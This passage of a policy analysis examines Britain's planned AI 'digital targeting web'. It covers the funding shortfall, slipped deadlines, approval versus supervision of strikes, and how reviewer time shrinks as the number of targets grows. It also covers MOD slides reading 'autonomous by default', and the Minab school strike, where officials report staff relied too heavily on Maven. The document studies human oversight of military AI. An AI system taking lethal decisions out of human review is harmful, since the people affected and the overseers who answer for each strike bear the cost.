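The £1.8 billion and £5.5 billion add up to £7.3 billion, which is £200 million short of the total, too large a gap to be due to rounding alone. The plan gives £200 million to two AI programmes that have no line of their own in its main spending table, and this might explain the gap. One of them, Taskforce RAID, is the AI investment fund that the reviewers asked for. It will receive £100 million over four years, or about 0.03% of planned defence spending.

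An MP overstated the targeting web's funding when he told Barrons it had "only" £7.5 billion before 2030. Nearly three-quarters of that is for the backbone, which includes data centres, secure networks and ordinary business software as well as military applications. The MP was right that much of the spending comes late. It averages about £1.9 billion a year until 2030 and at least £3.4 billion a year afterwards, and ministers have yet to secure the later money in a spending review.

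Barrons roughly estimates that carrying out all 62 of the defence review's recommendations would cost £24 billion more over the first four years than the government wanted to spend. The investment plan adds £15 billion over four years. If his estimate is right, there is still a gap of about £9 billion, and the targeting web has to compete with ships, housing and ammunition for funding.

### Progress against the deadlines

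The reviewers asked for a "minimum viable product", a first version good enough to use, in 2026. It is unclear from their wording whether they meant the web or the Secret Cloud it depends on. POST and RUSI both took it to mean the web. But in the investment plan, the UK government promises one only for the Secret Cloud, "later in 2026". RUSI had noted the year before that the cloud appeared to have missed two deadlines already. For the web, Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, who directs the MOD's Integrated Warfare Centre, told Janes in March 2026 to expect an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year, which is much easier to deliver than a minimum viable product.

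In May 2026 Barrons told Forces News that officials believed they were about halfway to the first stage. He was relaying their estimate and did not define the stage. If work began when the review came out and continued at the same pace, they would reach it in about April 2027. That would miss the 2026 date but leave time to deliver something in 2027.

Two other deadlines fell in July 2026. The MOD was supposed to set up the Digital Warfighter group by then, but the investment plan, published on 30 June, describes the work only as "underway". The MOD was also supposed to report to the Defence Secretary on whether its critical data flows were secure and reliable, but that report is internal, so it is hard for outsiders to check. The MOD's general record on the review is better, with 17 of the 19 recommendations due by the end of May delivered, according to Knighton. But as RUSI pointed out,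 most of the review's targets involve setting up institutions and processes, which is easier than making thousands of machines work together.

The biggest change is to the deadline. In 2025 RUSI reported that the government had committed to full operational capability by the end of 2027, but the investment plan now lists this among its investments for 2030 to 2035. The complete web has therefore slipped by at least two years, though ministers can still deliver a web of some kind in 2027. The plan also cites NATO's warning that Russia could be ready to attack the alliance by the end of the decade, so Britain may need the web before it is finished.

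RUSI expects the first serious test to be Steadfast Defender 2027, the next in NATO's largest series of exercises. For a good test, the MOD would need to compare similar units with and without the web while an opposing team jams their communications, and record how many targets each finds, attacks and hits. The results would give the MOD a basis for the lethality metric the reviewers requested.

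## How much of the targeting decision people should keep

Barrons has said little in public about which targeting decisions people should make themselves. He told the House of Commons Defence Committee in July 2026 that "clever people" would supervise the web's AI, but did not say whether a person should approve each strike, what these supervisors should check, or how the law of war should constrain the software. The SDR does not settle the question either. It refers to systems "making decisions at machine-speed", which would leave no time for a person to approve each one, but those decisions could include minor ones, such as how a drone steers around a tree.

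Barrons gave his fullest comments on autonomous weapons in an interview with The Telegraph in August 2017. *Killer robots are almost inevitable, former defence chief warns* (Hayden, 2017) reports that he thought such weapons were "bound to come" because they would be cheap and effective and would keep soldiers out of danger. He asked why anyone would send a 19-year-old with a rifle into a house first if a machine could go instead. He also doubted that a ban would work, and IBTimes UK's *Autonomous weapon systems are "bound to come", warns former UK defence chief* records that he pointed to the world's poor record of stopping weapons from spreading. In the same interview he promised that Britain would always keep a person involved, but that promise is nine years old, and a person can be "involved" in a strike in very different ways.

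### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

People can require a weapon to wait for their approval of each strike, or they can supervise a system that attacks unless someone stops it. They can also set limits in advance on where, when and against what kinds of target a system may attack, and then leave it to pick individual targets.

Military writers describe a person who gives approval as "in the loop". Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* uses "on the loop" for a person who sets the rules beforehand, then watches, ready to step in. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone may still follow those rules, but nobody can call it back.

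The choice between approval and supervision matters most when nobody responds, perhaps because the operator is busy or the link has failed. The strike then goes ahead under supervision but not under approval. Striking may be disastrous if the target was actually a bus, and so may holding back if the target was about to fire.

Commanders can combine these controls. In an example from War on the Rocks, an American national security website, a person draws a box around the area that drones may search, confirms the target they find, and accepts their plan of attack. Only the limit on the search area would still work if the drones lost contact with that person.

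Approval can also be weaker than it looks. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a December 2025 discussion of AI that recommends targets. Alex Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the panel that a false recommendation does harm only if a person both believes it and acts on it, so the safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or ignore recommendations. Panel members worried that AI might narrow people's opportunities to influence the result, and wanted the ministry to give users ways to disagree with the software. They added that software used long before a strike, for instance to decide what to look for, can have an "invisible" influence on the final choice.

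Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. An officer who sees a ranked list and an "approve" button has much less control than one who also sees the age of each image and the evidence against each target, and has time to read it.

### How much time each decision gets

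The more targets the targeting web finds, the less time people have to review each one. Ten reviewers each working 12 hours a day would have 7,200 minutes between them.

| Targets a day | Time for each with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed to spend 30 minutes on each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes | 5 |
| 1,000 | About 7 minutes | 42 |
| 3,000 | Under 2½ minutes | 125 |

The middle row is the rate Barrons attributes to the American campaign over Iran. The last row comes from RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, which mentions a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. An army with ten reviewers could truthfully say at any of these rates that a person approved each strike, but the approval would mean much less at the bottom of the table than at the top.

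Careful approval could still be possible on the table's figures. Forces of Britain's size could plausibly supply 125 reviewers, although the reviewers would need training in intelligence and law. The average also covers very different cases. A tank firing in an open field may need a few seconds' thought, while a building in a town may need hours. AI could help by sorting the easy cases from the hard ones and reading reports that analysts now read themselves. That would improve the checking only if commanders used the time saved to examine difficult targets more closely, rather than to add more targets.

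RUSI's paper also suggests making more time by delegating authority so that more commanders can decide. If ten headquarters each handle 100 of the 1,000 targets with ten reviewers of their own, every target gets 72 minutes again. But a junior commander may not have a lawyer or a good view of the wider war. RUSI pairs delegation with strong legal safeguards, training in how to manage risk, and clear rules on human control and accountability. It also wants allies to align their procedures, partly to avoid hitting the same target twice.

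If the failure rate stays the same, more strikes also mean more mistakes. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) calculates that a 1% failure rate at 1,000 strikes a day could mean ten incidents of civilian casualties every day. The 1% is an illustration, and the organisation campaigns against military drones and AI targeting, but the arithmetic is sound. The same rate at 100 strikes a day gives one incident, so a force that moved from 100 strikes to 1,000 would have to cut its failure rate to 0.1% to avoid causing more incidents. AI might make strikes more accurate, but a tenfold improvement would be hard to achieve with a system that also leaves people less time to check.

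### When speed is worth it

Some threats arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. If a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the crew have 50 seconds before it hits. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew have an average of five seconds for each. Navies already accept this. POST notes that automatic air defences react faster than human operators and have been in use for more than 20 years. It says Britain operates one of them, the Phalanx gun system.

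Air defence is a limited precedent, though. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, calls it the closest comparison to AI targeting, but stresses that such systems fire by themselves only under narrow conditions that people set beforehand. A fast object heading straight for a warship is also much easier to classify than a building full of people.

In attack, the value of speed depends on the target. The radar crew in the earlier invented example moves every half-hour, and the web can strike it in 20 minutes. A five-minute check would still leave time to hit it, but a fifteen-minute check would let it escape. A strike on a bridge can wait for a longer check because the bridge doesn't move.

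Jamming is a stronger reason to allow autonomy in attack. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming interferes. An army that insisted on human approval for every strike would give up some of those attacks, and its own soldiers might die because of it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* presents "decision making advantage" as one of AI's main benefits and refers to the American colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). A side that completes these steps faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. But a force that saves time on observing and orienting may act quickly on a false picture.

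Officials also argue that opponents will not show restraint. One told the Financial Times, in a remark that Semafor repeats, that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Barrons made a similar argument in 2017, saying that Britain would have to deal with lethal machines even if it did not plan to own any. This is a good reason to build fast defences, but a weaker reason to let British weapons choose whom to attack, unless slower approval would make Britain lose battles it could otherwise win. That will vary with the kind of target.

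### British policy and "autonomous by default"

Since 2022, MOD policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The MOD also says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* quotes that statement but dismisses the policy as "vague to the point of meaninglessness". In an earlier exchange, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), a member of the House of Lords asked how officers would know which weapons and practices were acceptable. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, replied that officials were exploring how to put the policy into practice.

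RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* explains the flexible wording as a focus on human judgement rather than strict human control over every battlefield action. It adds that commanders and analysts must remain accountable even when a weapon strikes without an explicit human decision. Some flexibility is sensible, because no single rule could suit both a Phalanx gun and an air strike on a town. But without published examples of what each context requires, outsiders cannot tell whether the MOD is following its own policy.

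The policy may also change soon. In mid-2026 the Financial Times reported, in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, that ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required".

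On 13 November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation, reported on slides that the MOD had released under freedom of information. The slides describe the targeting web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Carns had described nearly the opposite, with a person normally in the loop and autonomy for exceptional circumstances. The slides don't set policy, and the phrase would be unremarkable if it covered only moving data or sorting images. If it covers the decision to fire, it fits the 2022 policy only if "context-appropriate" is read very broadly.

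In July 2025 the MOD invited companies to develop AI software for the "Decide" stage of the Army's targeting, and it later gave contracts to 26 of them. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* reports that ASGARD keeps a person in the loop for now but could run without one. If so, removing that person would require only a change of rules or settings, which makes a clear written policy more important.

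The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel could have pressed for such a policy, but it rarely met. The MOD set it up in 2021 and describes it as meeting several times a year. Its eleventh meeting was in December 2025, ten months after its tenth. Members asked to meet more often. They also called it a "missed opportunity" that the SDR did not sufficiently recognise the MOD's responsibility for shaping the norms and laws on military AI. They wanted the MOD to consider the ethical risks of not using AI as well as those of using it.

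Drone Wars UK says the MOD has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The old panel could only advise, so replacing it removes no formal check on strikes. The MOD may face fewer awkward questions, depending on whom it appoints to the new group and whether it publishes the minutes.

### Which judgments to keep

The critics want different things. Drone Wars UK wants governments to resist the rush to use AI in warfare. Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability" and will inevitably mean more civilian casualties. Summers accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and argues that they should redesign it.

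His proposal rests on a distinction in British targeting doctrine. A legal adviser considers whether the forces could strike a target under international law, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, split a coalition, or turn local people against the troops they have been helping. The policy adviser has no fixed rule for deciding. Software may well come to estimate blast damage better than people do, but it is harder to see what data it could use to learn how a particular ally will react to a particular strike.

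Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgments people should keep making, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up attacks. This is more practical than asking people to approve everything, because they would spend their limited time on the questions that software handles worst, but it would not help much in a war that produced hundreds of such questions a day.

*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), which the campaign group Action on Armed Violence published on the same day as the Bureau's story, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and criticises the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. That failure is also a problem for supporters of the web, because the MOD cannot show that AI makes its strikes more accurate if it does not count the civilians they hurt. An earlier article, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton,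 2026), also objected to secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Drone Wars UK says at least 157 people died, the vast majority of them children. The school stood on the edge of a naval medical facility belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military force. It had once been part of the site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years, and satellite images showed the school's brightly painted walls and sports facilities. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the campaign.

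The cause is less certain. The Pentagon announced an inquiry in March but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg News, which Drone Wars UK quotes at length. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously that staff had matched sites against a library of possible targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand targets. The officials said some staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent information, and some relied too much on its AI. These officials presumably know the evidence, but they may also have colleagues or institutions to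 protect.

Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. It also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Bloomberg reports that the company has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag errors people may have missed, though this is not an admission of fault. Palantir's and the officials' accounts could both be right, because people can approve a target and still assume the software has checked it.

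If the officials are right, human approval failed to protect the school because the people giving it had too little time and too much trust in the system. The building had been there for years, so the pressure came from the number of targets, not from the need to hit a moving one quickly. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, sets out the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which appears in an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions and in Britain's military manual. Very little may be feasible in the seconds before a missile hits a ship, but it is usually feasible to check a recent image of a fixed building.

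The case does not show that AI selected the school, or that staff without Maven would have noticed the mistake. Old data caused such errors long before modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed outdated maps. Minab also does not show how often a British targeting web would go wrong, because Britain would have its own staff, rules and software, and probably far fewer targets.

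It bears on Barrons' argument because he told MPs that the campaign over Iran was "a digital targeting web in action". Anyone using the campaign as evidence for the web should consider its mistakes as well as its thousand targets a day. One precaution would be to drop a fixed target from the list unless someone had recently confirmed what it was. This would reduce the number of strikes, because staff would have to leave out any targets they could not recheck in time.
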